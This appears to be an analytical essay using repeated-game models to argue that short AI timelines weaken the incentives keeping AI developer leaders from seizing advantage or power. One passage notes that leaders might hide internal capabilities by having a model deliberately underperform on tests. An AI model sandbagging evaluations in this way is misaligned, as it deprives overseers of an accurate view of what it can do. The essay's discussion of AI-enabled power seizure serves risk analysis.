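# Known and uncertain endpoints: how short AI timelines weaken the restraint that comes from future dealings

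## Why the prospect of future dealings restrains people

The shadow of the future is the effect that possible later rewards and punishments from others have on a person's choices today. Game theorists use it to explain why self-interested people show restraint, which the technical literature calls cooperation. They forgo a gain that they could take now at others' expense because they expect to deal with those others again. Aumann (2005), in his Nobel lecture *War and Peace*, gives the example of a businessman who cheats his customers. He may profit for a while, but he soon has no business. The example assumes that the business would otherwise have a future. A businessman who expects to close next month has much less reason to be honest, and one who only suspects that he may have to close is somewhere in between.

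The same reasoning applies to the people who run AI developers, some of whom expect transformative AI within a few years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over its arrival date. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years.

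Suppose the leader of an AI developer could gain an advantage this year by betraying others' trust, perhaps by keeping the strongest model for a small private group or quietly dropping a safety commitment that rivals still honour. At present, staff could respond by resigning or going to the press, investors could refuse the next round of funding, customers could leave, rivals could drop the same commitment, and governments could investigate. They may never need to, because a leader who expects these responses has reason enough to be careful.

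### The stage game and the critical discount factor

A small model shows how much future it takes to make a leader careful. The leader and "the others" play the same game every round, and a round can stand for a year. Game theorists call this single round the stage game. Each side either shows restraint or breaks it, and the payoffs, in whatever units the players care about, are these (the leader's first):

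| | Others show restraint | Others break restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Leader breaks restraint** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, R = 3 is the payoff per round under mutual restraint, T = 5 is what a player gets once for breaking restraint while the other side still shows it, and P = 1 is the payoff per round after restraint has collapsed. If the players meet only once, breaking restraint gives a higher payoff whether the other side shows restraint (5 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). Both therefore break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

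Now suppose that they meet every year without end, and that each side follows a trigger strategy, showing restraint until someone fails to and never again afterwards. *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, works through the leader's choice with these same payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that the leader gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A leader with δ = 0.8 values 10 units next year as much as 8 now.

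Lasting restraint is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Breaking restraint now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) leaves 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so δ ≥ 1/2. With letters in place of numbers, the same steps give

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

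The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest discount factor at which the threat of lasting punishment sustains restraint. A leader who abandons restraint gains T − R = 2 at once and loses R − P = 2 in every later round, so restraint holds if the later losses, discounted to the present, total at least 2.

A threat restrains a leader only if the leader believes the others would carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma they would. The second step of the proof in Ozdaglar's *Repeated Games* (2010) shows that once restraint has collapsed, breaking it is each side's best reply to the other side's breaking it, so the punisher does no worse by punishing. Outside the model, punishing others often means losing something. An engineer who resigns in protest gives up a salary, and an investor who pulls out may take a loss. Aumann answers that others can punish those who fail to punish.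 For example, fear of being reported keeps a driver from offering a policeman a bribe and keeps the policeman from accepting one. In Aumann's account, such chains of punishment hold much of society together, but everyone in them must expect to be around later.

The model also overstates how well the threat of punishment works, because it treats staff, investors, customers, rivals and governments as one player who notices a breach and responds at the next opportunity. In Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, restraint requires both enough weight on the future and fast enough observation of how others behave. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the leader collects T twice before the punishment starts, so δ² must reach (T − R)/(T − P), and the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. AI developers can hide a lot. Forethought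 warns that a few leaders might conceal how capable their internal systems are, even by having a model deliberately underperform on tests.

### A larger prize

The standard payoffs make the temptation modest. Lasting control over a technology that reshapes the economy would be worth far more than one good year. If T rises to 20 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint is still worth 3/(1 − δ), but breaking it is now worth 20 + δ/(1 − δ). The condition becomes 3 ≥ 20 − 19δ, so the critical discount factor is 17/19, or about 0.89. Jackson and colleagues take the intermediate case of T = 10 and get 7/9. The critical value approaches 1 as T grows but stays below 1 for any finite T, so in this model a sufficiently patient player who foresees no end to the game can resist any finite temptation.

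In a starker example from Aumann, Rowena chooses each year between splitting a sum evenly with Colin, 10 each, and taking 100 for herself and leaving him 1. Colin can respond only by wiping out both their shares. If he threatens to do so every year after her first greedy division, that division gains her an extra 90 today but loses her 10 a year afterward. The threat deters her only if her discount factor is at least 0.9. Below that, what Aumann calls "a one-time coup now" may outweigh everything that follows.

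The critical value also depends on the reward for mutual restraint and the harshness of punishment. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) kept T at 48 and P at 20 but cut the reward for mutual restraint from 40 to 24, which raised the critical discount factor from 0.29 to 0.86. People are harder to restrain when they have little to gain from good relations. Harsher punishment lowers the critical value. If the others could hold the leader to −10 per round instead of 1, through prosecution or the loss of the company, the critical value for a prize of 20 would drop from 0.89 to 17/30, about 0.57. Restraint is therefore possible even when the prize is large, as long as somebody can still impose large penalties.

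### A constant chance that the game ends

Nothing lasts for ever, and the model does not need it to. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p, the continuation probability, that another round follows. The remaining 1 − p is the hazard, the chance that the interaction ends in a given period, provided it has not ended before. The next round takes place with probability p, the one after it with probability p², and so on. A leader whose patience is β, meaning the weight they would give to next year's payoff if it were certain to come, therefore values a payoff t rounds away at βᵗ × pᵗ, or (βp)ᵗ. These are the same sums as before, with βp in place of δ. Luna, in *Repeated Games*, calls this product the effective discount factor:

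effective discount factor = patience × continuation probability.

A constant chance that dealings will end has the same effect as impatience. A leader who cares a great deal about the future but doubts that it will come behaves like one who cares little about it. Fréchette and Yuksel confirm that the two are equivalent in theory for risk-neutral players, but their laboratory subjects responded to them slightly differently.

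Rearranged, the formula also gives the largest hazard at which restraint survives. The table lists this limit for a perfectly patient leader and for one with β = 0.95, who discounts by 5% a year. The last column gives the expected length of the game, counting the present round, at the second leader's limit.

| Prize T | Critical discount factor | Largest hazard, β = 1 | Largest hazard, β = 0.95 | Expected rounds at that hazard |
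|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 50% | 47% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 22% | 18% | 6 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 11% | 6% | 17 |

Players facing the ordinary temptation still hold back even if they expect only about two rounds. When the large prize is at stake, however, a yearly chance above roughly 6% that their dealings will end is enough to remove that restraint. Whether AI forecasts imply a chance that high is an empirical question.

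When the hazard is constant, the expected future never gets shorter. After ten years at a hazard of 10%, the players still expect ten more rounds on average, as they did at the start, so a leader who finds restraint worthwhile in the first year finds it worthwhile in every year. The expected future does get shorter when the hazard rises from year to year or when everyone knows the date of the last round. With a known last round, restraint can unravel from the end backwards.

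### The folk theorem

The prisoner's dilemma is a special case of a broader result, which game theorists call the folk theorem because they believed it before anyone had published a proof. An equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, any outcome that gives every player more than the others could force them down to can be sustained in every round by some equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version in which the players discount the future and every threat is one that the punishers would carry out. For more than two players, they needed an extra condition so that the group can reward those who punish. Aumann interprets repetition as an enforcement mechanism. When no court can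 enforce an agreement to show restraint, the prospect of the next round may do so instead.

The theorem shows that restraint is possible but gives no reason to expect it. Breaking restraint in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are, because nobody gains from showing restraint alone. Fréchette and Yuksel point out that the theory has offered little help in predicting which of the many equilibria people will reach. Repetition can even leave players worse off. Ozdaglar constructs a game whose single-round equilibrium pays each player 2, and shows that patient players who repeat it can get stuck on 1 each, kept there by threats of something worse. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence, and adding repeated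 play to the model similarly made the competitive incentives worse. The model bears only loosely on the case here because its players are states, which don't answer to staff or investors as a company's leader does.

The theory's predictions are much firmer below the critical value. No threat available in the game can then make mutual restraint in every round worthwhile, because the worst the other side can impose is P. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium at any discount factor under 1/2 is for both players to break restraint every time. With the payoffs used here, the players could still take turns exploiting each other down to a discount factor of 0.25, but that is not really restraint. A leader may also hold back out of conscience, which the model can represent only as a smaller T, because the prize is worth less to a leader who would be ashamed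 of it.

### What "the end" means

The game ends for a shop on the day it closes, but for an AI developer it need not end with the company or the world. The leader is restrained because others treat someone who has kept faith differently from someone who has not. Once others can no longer do so, the game is over in the relevant sense, even if the leader lives comfortably for another forty years. The arithmetic above still holds, because payoffs that are the same whatever the leader did earlier cancel from the comparison. If breaking restraint improves the leader's position after the end, that advantage belongs in T.

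Forethought gives the fullest account of how such an end could come about. Today even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of all of them while obeying one person or a small group. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose their force, and a leader could replace even the supporters who had helped. This argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought also holds that countermeasures such as outside audits, or giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems, could make the risk very low. Each of these keeps someone able to respond, which in the model's terms postpones the end.

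The power to respond may also fade before it disappears. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as strong hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model spread, a political disruption will need fewer participants. There would then be fewer people who could refuse to take part. In the stage game, this gradual loss raises P, because collapse hurts the leader less. If P rises from 1 to 2, the critical discount factor for the ordinary prize rises from 0.5 to 0.67 with no change in the hazard.

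### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that short timelines weaken restraint runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI may end other people's power to punish whoever controls it.
2. For someone with short timelines, that end is probably near.
3. A nearer end means a higher hazard, and a higher hazard lowers the effective discount factor.
4. When the effective discount factor is below the critical value, the threat of punishment no longer sustains restraint.

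Therefore a leader with short timelines may seize an advantage that the same leader, with longer timelines, would have left alone.

The first two premises are claims about AI and about what its developers believe, and the other two are arithmetic, given the model. The conclusion also depends on the leader's initial discount factor, because restraint holds until that factor falls below the critical value. If a leader with patience 0.95 comes to think that the yearly hazard is 10% rather than 2%, the effective discount factor falls from 0.93 to 0.86. That is enough to break restraint when the prize is 20, where the critical value is 0.89, but not when the prize is 10.

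## A known last round, and what it takes for restraint to unravel

A game with a constant hazard of one third lasts three rounds on average, and the threat of punishment can still restrain patient players who face the ordinary prize. If everyone instead knows that the game will last exactly three rounds, the average length is the same, but in theory nobody shows restraint in any round.

### Three rounds, worked backwards

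The argument starts with round three, the last one. Neither player can be rewarded or punished afterwards, so whatever happened earlier, they face the one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which both break restraint and get 1.

Both players can work this out in round two. They will each get 1 in round three whatever they do now, so for a patient player the future adds 1 to every payoff in the table. Breaking restraint then brings 6 instead of 4 if the other side shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if it does not, so both break it again. In round one the future adds 2 to every payoff. Breaking restraint brings 7 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 2, so restraint fails there too. Each player ends up with 3 in total, but would have had 9 if both had shown restraint throughout.

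Game theorists call this method backward induction because it starts at the last round and works back to the first. Patience doesn't preserve restraint, because the later payoffs that a patient player cares about are the same whatever the player does now. A longer game doesn't preserve it either, since with 300 rounds the argument has 300 steps and reaches the same conclusion.

Threats that players would not carry out cannot sustain restraint. If an equilibrium included restraint, there would be a last round in which some player showed it. That player could gain at least 1 by breaking restraint in that round. The player would lose nothing later, because both sides were already going to break restraint in every later round and the other side has no worse punishment. Players therefore never show restraint in equilibrium. Neyman's early discussion paper *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners'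 Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* states the strongest form of this result, which holds for every equilibrium of the finite game, even if the players can coordinate through signals from a mediator.

By this argument, if an AI developer's leader and staff all knew that the staff would lose their leverage at the end of 2029, restraint between them would already fail in 2027.

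The argument that restraint unravels assumes a stage game with only one equilibrium, players who take every available gain, and an end that is common knowledge. Restraint can survive if any of these is missing.

### Whether the end still holds a threat

Restraint failed in round three because the players had nothing left to offer or threaten each other with. Suppose that after round three they each decide whether to sign a settlement. If both sign, they get 4 each, and if neither signs, they get 1 each. A player who signs alone gets 0 and the other gets 1. Both signing is an equilibrium and so is neither signing, so the players can plan to sign only if both have shown restraint. A player who breaks restraint in round three now gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the settlement, so restraint holds. It also holds in rounds one and two, where a player would lose even more by breaking it.

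*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) builds a general theory on this idea. It treats every repeated game as a finite stretch of rounds followed by an end-game of unspecified form and length. The threat in the end-game is how much a player would lose if the others switched from the intended equilibrium to a worse one. When this threat is large enough, a version of the folk theorem holds for the stretch before the end-game, however long that stretch is. Benoît and Krishna's 1985 theorem is a special case, in which the final rounds can serve as the end-game because the stage game gives every player two different equilibrium payoffs.

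Benoît and Krishna conclude that the distinction between finite and infinite games is of limited use. Games with a known last round can support restraint. Benoît and Krishna also construct a game with no last round in which restraint fails from the start, because the weight on the future keeps shrinking. Restraint depends on how much a player can still lose at the end. In the running example, the threatened loss has to offset the 2 that a player would gain from a breach in the last ordinary round. With a prize of 20, it has to offset 17.

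Sometimes the breach itself makes later punishment impossible. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, analyses two players who share a resource and can each, at any time, seize it and end the relationship. Suppose that sharing pays each player 3 a year and that a payoff next year is worth four fifths of the same payoff now. A player who seizes the resource alone gets 5 in the first year and leaves the other with 1, while two who seize it together get 2 each, and all these prizes grow by 10% a year. These numbers satisfy the conditions of Seven's theorem, which implies that both players seize the resource in the first year and get 2 each, even though sharing for ever would be worth 15 to each.

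The reason is again backward induction, although the game has no fixed end. In about 35 years the prize would be so large that either player would rather take it than wait. A year before that, each player expects the other to seize it the next year and prefers to move first, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. If the prize stayed at 5, sharing for ever would be an equilibrium. AI developers may be more like these players than like partners with a fixed closing date. Control over AI becomes more valuable as the systems improve, and whoever takes control may thereby leave everyone else unable to respond.

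Players can also create a threat on purpose. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, propose a scheme in which every player may leave a sum with a neutral intermediary after each round. The intermediary returns the money when the game ends, but keeps it if the player has broken restraint. In the three-round game, deposits of 1 after rounds one and two are just enough for patient players, because by round three each has 2 at stake, as much as a breach would gain. Nobody has to force players to pay, because if one skips a deposit, the others treat that as a breach and stop showing restraint. Salizzoni and colleagues find that two or three rounds can be enough for their mechanism to work in a prisoner's dilemma.

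The deposit scheme relies on an intermediary who can still withhold the money at the end. With a prize of 20, each player would need 17 at stake in the last round, almost twice the payoff from three rounds of mutual restraint. A leader who had gained control of much of the economy might not miss the deposit, or might take it back. Deposits therefore work better against smaller temptations, such as quietly dropping a safety commitment, than against an attempt to take power.

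A threat may also develop without anyone planning it. In *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) consider players who find a breach less attractive the longer they cooperate. If T fell from 5 to 2.5 by round three, restraint would be the better reply to restraint in that round, while a breach would remain the better reply to a breach. Round three would then have two equilibria, with payoffs of 3 and 1, and the fear of landing in the worse one could protect restraint in the earlier rounds. Years of working together may well change people in this way, but for AI developers the prize is probably growing at the same time.

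### Players who leave some gains alone

Most people do not pursue every possible gain, and game theorists allow for this with near-optimal equilibria, in which players may pass up small improvements. In Radner's 1980 version, which Benoît and Krishna incorporate into their synthesis, no player could gain more than a small amount ε per round, on average, by switching to another strategy.

Suppose both sides follow the trigger strategy in a ten-round game. A player does best by breaking restraint only in the last round, which gains 2. (Breaking it one round earlier gains 2 and then loses 2.) The gain averages 0.2 a round over ten rounds, and 0.02 over a hundred. Players who ignore gains this small will show restraint to the end.

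Benoît and Krishna mention the obvious criticism that a small average can hide a large total. One can cap the total instead, but near the end even a modest total may be a large share of what remains to be gained. In the last round of the running example, a player who shows restraint gives up 2 out of a possible 5. If the prize is 20, the player gives up 17. Averaged over ten rounds, that is 1.7 a round, more than half the payoff from restraint. Indifference to small gains may explain why people stay decent to their colleagues after giving notice, but it does little to explain why anyone would pass up lasting control over a powerful technology.

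Seven relaxes the theory in a different direction. In what Seven calls a simple Nash equilibrium, a player chooses a rule and a single probability of following it, and that probability applies in every round. A player can become less reliable, but only throughout the game. Nobody can follow the trigger strategy faithfully for nine rounds and drop it in the tenth. For a game of N rounds, Seven proves that full adherence to the trigger strategy is such an equilibrium exactly when

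(N − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

The factor of 2 comes from averaging. A player who slips with a tiny probability in each round is about equally likely to slip in any of them, so a slip leaves (N − 1)/2 rounds of punishment on average. Each of those rounds reduces the player's payoff by R − P, and the total loss must be at least the gain of T − R. With the running example's payoffs, the condition is 2(N − 1) ≥ 4, or N ≥ 3. Restraint can therefore hold in every round of the three-round game, where backward induction had eliminated it. A prize of 10 requires at least 8 rounds, and a prize of 20 at least 18.

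This result applies to a developer only if its leader cannot make an exception. The breach to worry about here is one in the last round alone, which Seven's players cannot commit. A large company that runs on standing policies may come fairly close to following one rule every year, but a person who controls access to the strongest model needs to depart from the rule only once to commit that breach.

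### Knowing that others know

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Backward induction needs one layer of this knowledge for each round. In the last round of a three-round game, I only need to know that the game is about to end to abandon restraint. To abandon it in round two, I must expect you to abandon it in round three whatever I do, so I must know that you know when the game ends. In round one, I must know that you know that I know. A game of 100 rounds needs 100 layers, and few people can keep track of more than three or four.

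For restraint to unravel, the players need common knowledge of a latest possible end date, but they don't need to know exactly when the game will end. If everyone openly accepts that the game will be over by 2032, then 2032 is a last round for anyone who gets that far, and restraint unravels backward from there.

Game theorists have known since the 1980s that restraint can survive when this premise fails. Heller's *Three steps ahead* (2015) credits Samuelson (1987) and Neyman (1999) with showing that a slight departure from common knowledge of the final round is enough for an equilibrium in which players almost always cooperate. Samuelson assumes that players have private information about the number of rounds, which is a much weaker assumption than complete uncertainty. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small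 chance that the other player is committed to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, can also sustain cooperation for most of a finite game.

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, considers a very small departure from common knowledge of the game's length. The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, which was a single round in the earlier discussion paper. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to a depth of ε times the number of rounds. The length deviates from its average by an exponentially small amount. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε at 1%, there is a 99% chance that everyone knows the length, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for ten layers. Backward induction needs a thousand layers, and Neyman proves that this shortfall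 makes cooperation possible.

Cooperation can survive even when each player is sure of a latest possible end, as long as each is unsure what latest end the other has in mind. *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault 1997) models players who each know an upper bound on the length of the game but think the opponent may be overestimating it. They can still sustain cooperation if they discount the future only a little and enough rounds remain. *Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Experiments without a Commonly Known End* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke 2012) reports a laboratory version of this situation, in which one player was given the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower. A player who saw 20 could not tell whether the game would last 20 rounds or 25.

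### Private deadlines

Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024) is the most useful account here because each player privately knows for certain when their own part in the game will end. In Salmi's model, showing restraint lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other player's by a larger fixed amount. The running example fits this model if the payoff for showing restraint alone is −1 instead of 0, so that restraint always lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 4. Salmi's players do not discount the future.

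Imagine two partners, Ana and Ben, who each have a 10% chance of leaving each round. The game ends when either leaves. Each learns their own leaving date at the start, but not the other's, and plans to show restraint until their own last round unless the other stops first. Ana will leave after round 20, and it is now round 19.

Ben doesn't know that round 20 is the last, so Ana can't use backward induction to conclude that round 20 is lost and nothing protects round 19. The chance that his own date lies beyond round 20 is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and in that case he will show restraint in round 20 as long as she shows it in round 19. By showing restraint in round 19, she loses 2 and has an 81% chance of gaining 4, an expected 3.24. She therefore holds back in round 19 and exploits him in round 20.

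If each player stays with probability s per round, the condition is 4s² ≥ 2, or s² ≥ 1/2, so each player's chance of leaving can be up to 29% per round. The condition would be the same if neither knew when they would leave. The players therefore lose only one round of mutual restraint when they know the end privately, but would lose all of it if that knowledge were public.

This result assumes that the two dates are independent, but both partners leave together if their employer goes bankrupt. Salmi therefore adds a probability α that the dates coincide. When α is high, Ana has to assume that round 20 is Ben's last round too. He will then break restraint in round 20 whatever she does in round 19, so nothing deters her from breaking it first. With the running numbers, simple trigger strategies can work only if α is below one third. The limit is this low because news of one's own approaching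 end is evidence that the end is shared. A shared end always appears in Ana's calendar, whereas if the dates are separate, the nearer one is in Ben's calendar half the time. A prior probability of one third thus rises to one half by the time she decides. With a prize of 20, the limit is about 1 in 18.

Salmi's main theorem is that restraint can survive even so. For any α below 1, some equilibrium gives the players almost the full payoff of mutual restraint if the hazard is low enough. This requires mixed strategies, meaning that players choose at random, with set probabilities, whether to break restraint. Each player always shows restraint while their own end date is far off and starts to randomise as it approaches. Each further round of restraint is then evidence that the other player's end date is not so close, because someone about to leave would probably have broken restraint by now.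 That evidence keeps the expected reward for restraint high enough to outweigh the immediate gain from breaking it.

The arithmetic is easiest in a variant that is also closer to the situation of AI developers. Both players face the same last round, and each independently learns its date with some probability, say 90%. A player who doesn't learn the date keeps showing restraint. Under Salmi's condition, players who do know it must be indifferent between showing restraint and not in each round of the final stretch. Since showing restraint lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and the other side's restraint raises it by 4, the other side must show restraint both in this round and in the next with a probability of exactly one half. Only the uninformed 10% show restraint in the last round, so the chance of unbroken restraint on the other side is 20% two rounds before the last, 40% four rounds before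 and 80% six rounds before. It is 100% in earlier rounds, so the informed players begin to randomise six rounds before the last.

The same calculation for other cases gives the number of rounds before the last at which informed players first risk a breach:

| Chance that each player knows the date | Prize 5 | Prize 10 | Prize 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 18 | 40 |
| 99% | 12 | 36 | 82 |
| 99.9% | 18 | 54 | 124 |

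(For the larger prizes, Salmi's set-up makes it much worse to show restraint alone: the payoff is −6 with a prize of 10 and −16 with a prize of 20.)

With the ordinary prize, even if each player knows the date with a probability of 99.9%, restraint is safe until 18 rounds before the last, which is a small part of a long game. With the large prize in the right-hand column, restraint between informed players starts to break down 40 years before the end if a round is a year. In the equilibrium that Salmi constructs, informed players who start with 40 years or less remaining break restraint at once. A leader who expects transformative AI within ten years is well within that range. Treating each round as a month does not help if the prize stays the same size, because a month of good relations is worth less than a year of them. Some doubt about what others know can protect restraint in an ordinary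 partnership, but it offers much less protection when the prize is large and the time is short.

### Private warnings and public milestones

People inside an AI developer may see the results of a training run well before anyone else. Suppose a few of them conclude from an internal test that within a year or so nobody outside their group will be able to respond to what they do. If nobody else knows this, they are in Ana's position. Staff, rivals and officials still expect a long future and would punish a breach, so the insiders have a selfish reason to keep behaving well until the last round. Their good conduct is then poor evidence of their intentions, because someone who planned to break restraint at the end would behave the same way.

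If the developer instead demonstrated on stage a system that could run the company without its staff, everybody would see it and see everybody else watching. Such a milestone could end restraint at once, years before the game ends. But it would set off backward induction only if people also agreed openly on a latest date for the end of the game. As long as their forecasts differ by years and they know it, some of the doubt that sustains restraint will remain after the demonstration.

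Such doubt may fade. Salmi expects the positive result to fail if the players' dates become more synchronised over time, or if they learn each other's dates by waiting, because the final stretch of randomising grows longer and firm restraint ends early. Rival developers can follow the same published results and hire each other's staff. Each new milestone could bring their forecasts closer together and let each developer see what the others now believe.

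Restraint can break down earlier when players compete to foresee the end. In Heller's model, players choose how many rounds in advance they will privately learn when the game ends. If everyone learns it three rounds ahead, the arrival of that round is common knowledge, and everyone breaks restraint from then on. A player who learned it four rounds ahead would do better by breaking restraint one round earlier. Heller finds that when players are very likely to see how much foresight their opponents have, they keep seeking longer foresight and breaking restraint earlier. When they see it only some of the time, there can be a stable mix in which some players look one round ahead and others three. The short-sighted players do well because opponents who recognise them keep to restraint for an extra round. By the same logic, an AI developer known to be good at forecasting its own progress may give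 its rivals a reason to move early.

The relation between a leader and everyone else is unequal, since only the leader may be about to stop needing the others. A version of Salmi's model also covers this case. One partner knows when they will leave, and the other has probably found out. The partner who is staying can hide this knowledge by continuing to show restraint some of the time. This sustains the leaver's belief that the secret is safe, which gives the leaver a reason to hold back a little longer. If the model is right, employees who suspect that their leader will soon be able to do without them would prolong the leader's restraint by hiding their suspicion.

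Salmi advises organisations to tell people privately about an approaching end instead of announcing it. This may be good advice for a small law firm, because one bad round at the end of a long partnership hardly affects the average, and the partners keep the good years before it. The advice suits AI badly, because somebody may take lasting control in the last round. Secrecy would keep the others trusting until that round, when their trust would do them the most harm. A public warning might end restraint earlier, but it would reach staff, investors and governments while they could still act.

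## An end that becomes more likely over time

Most relationships have neither a known end date nor a constant yearly risk of ending. A shop in a shrinking town, for example, becomes a little more likely to close each year. Similarly, the leader of an AI developer may think that outsiders will almost certainly keep their power to respond this year, will probably keep it next year, and may well have lost it a few years later. Restraint can unravel even though this leader has no known last round to reason back from. Whether it does depends largely on whether the yearly risk ever falls again and whether players can vary how much restraint they show.

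### Counting the rounds at stake

Let δ(t) be the effective discount factor in round t, which may now change from round to round. Let L(t) be the expected number of rounds still to come after round t, discounted to round t. The next round counts for δ(t), and the rounds beyond it count only if the next one happens, so

L(t) = δ(t) × (1 + L(t + 1)).

If δ never changes, this gives L = δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 9 when δ is 0.9.

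A breach still gains T − R at once and loses R − P in each later round, of which there are now L(t) in discounted terms. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

L(t) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1. It rises to 3.5 with a prize of 10 and to 8.5 with a prize of 20. For a constant δ, these thresholds correspond to the critical discount factors of 0.50, 0.78 and 0.89.

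The condition assumes that both sides would show restraint in every later round. If they are going to abandon restraint in one of those rounds anyway, a player loses nothing in that round by defecting earlier, so the count of rounds must exclude it.

Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic. The two sides always plan to act alike, and a side that shows restraint while the other does not gets a payoff of −1 instead of 0, as in the version of the running example that fits Salmi's model. Neither assumption changes the threshold. They rule out arrangements in which the sides take turns exploiting each other.

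### A rise that lasts

Suppose δ is 0.9 for ten rounds and 0.4 from round 11 onwards. The game has no known last round, because there is always some chance of another. From round 11, L is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Even if both sides meant to show restraint for ever, that future would be too small to deter a breach, so restraint fails from round 11 onwards.

In round 10 the players still have a good chance of meeting again, but both will abandon restraint in any later round. Neither has anything to lose by abandoning it in round 10, so both do. The same reasoning applies to round 9 and every earlier round.

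A player who looked only at the expected length of the game would miss this. In round one L is about 6.1, six times the threshold, but restraint will fail in every round counted in that total. Backward induction therefore works without a final date, as long as everyone agrees that after some point no threat will be large enough to sustain restraint.

### A rise that passes

Now suppose that δ is 0.4 for two rounds and 0.9 for good afterwards. From round three, L is 9. In round two it is 0.4 × (1 + 9) = 4, and in round one it is 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2. Both values are above 1, so restraint holds from the start, even though L in round one is only a third of what it was in the game that unravelled. If the players are perfectly patient, so that δ is just the continuation probability, a 16% chance of reaching round three is enough to restrain them.

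A foreseen and permanent rise in the hazard thus acts like a known end, while a temporary peak need not. Economists have found a similar asymmetry in price-fixing. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) cites a model by Haltiwanger and Harrington in which demand follows a predictable cycle, and firms can sustain higher prices while demand is growing than while it is shrinking. In a shrinking market, a firm that undercuts its partners gains a lot today compared with what it could lose later.

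Restraint can also fail because a peak lasts too long. With three rounds at 0.4 before the recovery, L in the first of them is 0.4 × (1 + 2) = 1.2, which is still enough. With four, L in the first is 0.4 × (1 + 1.2) = 0.88, so restraint fails in that round. This makes it fail in the earlier rounds too. One round before the peak, δ is 0.9, but the players have no restraint to lose in the next round, so L is only 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79. One round earlier, it is 0.71. The players show restraint only from the second round of the peak, when the safer period is close enough to sustain it.

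When the prize is larger, restraint can survive only a much smaller temporary rise in the hazard. If the prize is 10, restraint survives one round at 0.4 but not two. If the prize is 20, even a mild peak makes restraint fail. Suppose that perfectly patient players face a hazard of 10% in every year except one, when it is 20%. In that year L is 0.8 × 10 = 8, just short of the 8.5 they need. Restraint fails in that year and, by the same backward reasoning, in every year before it.

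For AI developers, restraint depends heavily on what people expect after the dangerous years. If AI gradually replaces the work that gives staff, officials and investors their leverage, the rise in the hazard is permanent. The rise would be temporary if someone could seize control of the strongest systems for only a few years, before outside audits with legal force made the systems' owners answerable again. A leader who expects to be one of several developers subject to those audits has a reason to behave well before they begin. Credible plans for later oversight can therefore strengthen restraint now, though with a prize of 20 the dangerous period would have to be very mild.

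### Where the decline stops

The game without a last round that Benoît and Krishna construct shows how much can depend on the level at which the discount factor settles. In it, the factor in round t is

δ(t) = 1/2 + γᵗ/2,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, the players start out very patient, but their discount factor always sinks towards one half without quite reaching it. Mutual restraint pays 2 and mutual breach pays 0. A player who shows restraint alone gets −3, while the one who exploits that restraint gets x.

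When x is 5, the players never show restraint, however close γ is to 1. When x is 4 and γ is close enough to 1, they can sustain any outcome that the folk theorem allows, including restraint in every round.

The formula for L explains the difference. As the discount factor approaches one half, L approaches 1 from above. A temptation of 4 requires L to be at least (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and it always is. A temptation of 5 requires L to be at least (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. L eventually falls below 1.5 and stays there, so restraint unravels from that point. The same sequence of discount factors can therefore sustain restraint or destroy it, depending on the payoffs. Similarly, a single forecast of AI progress could leave a developer willing to keep small promises but unwilling to hold back when the prize is large.

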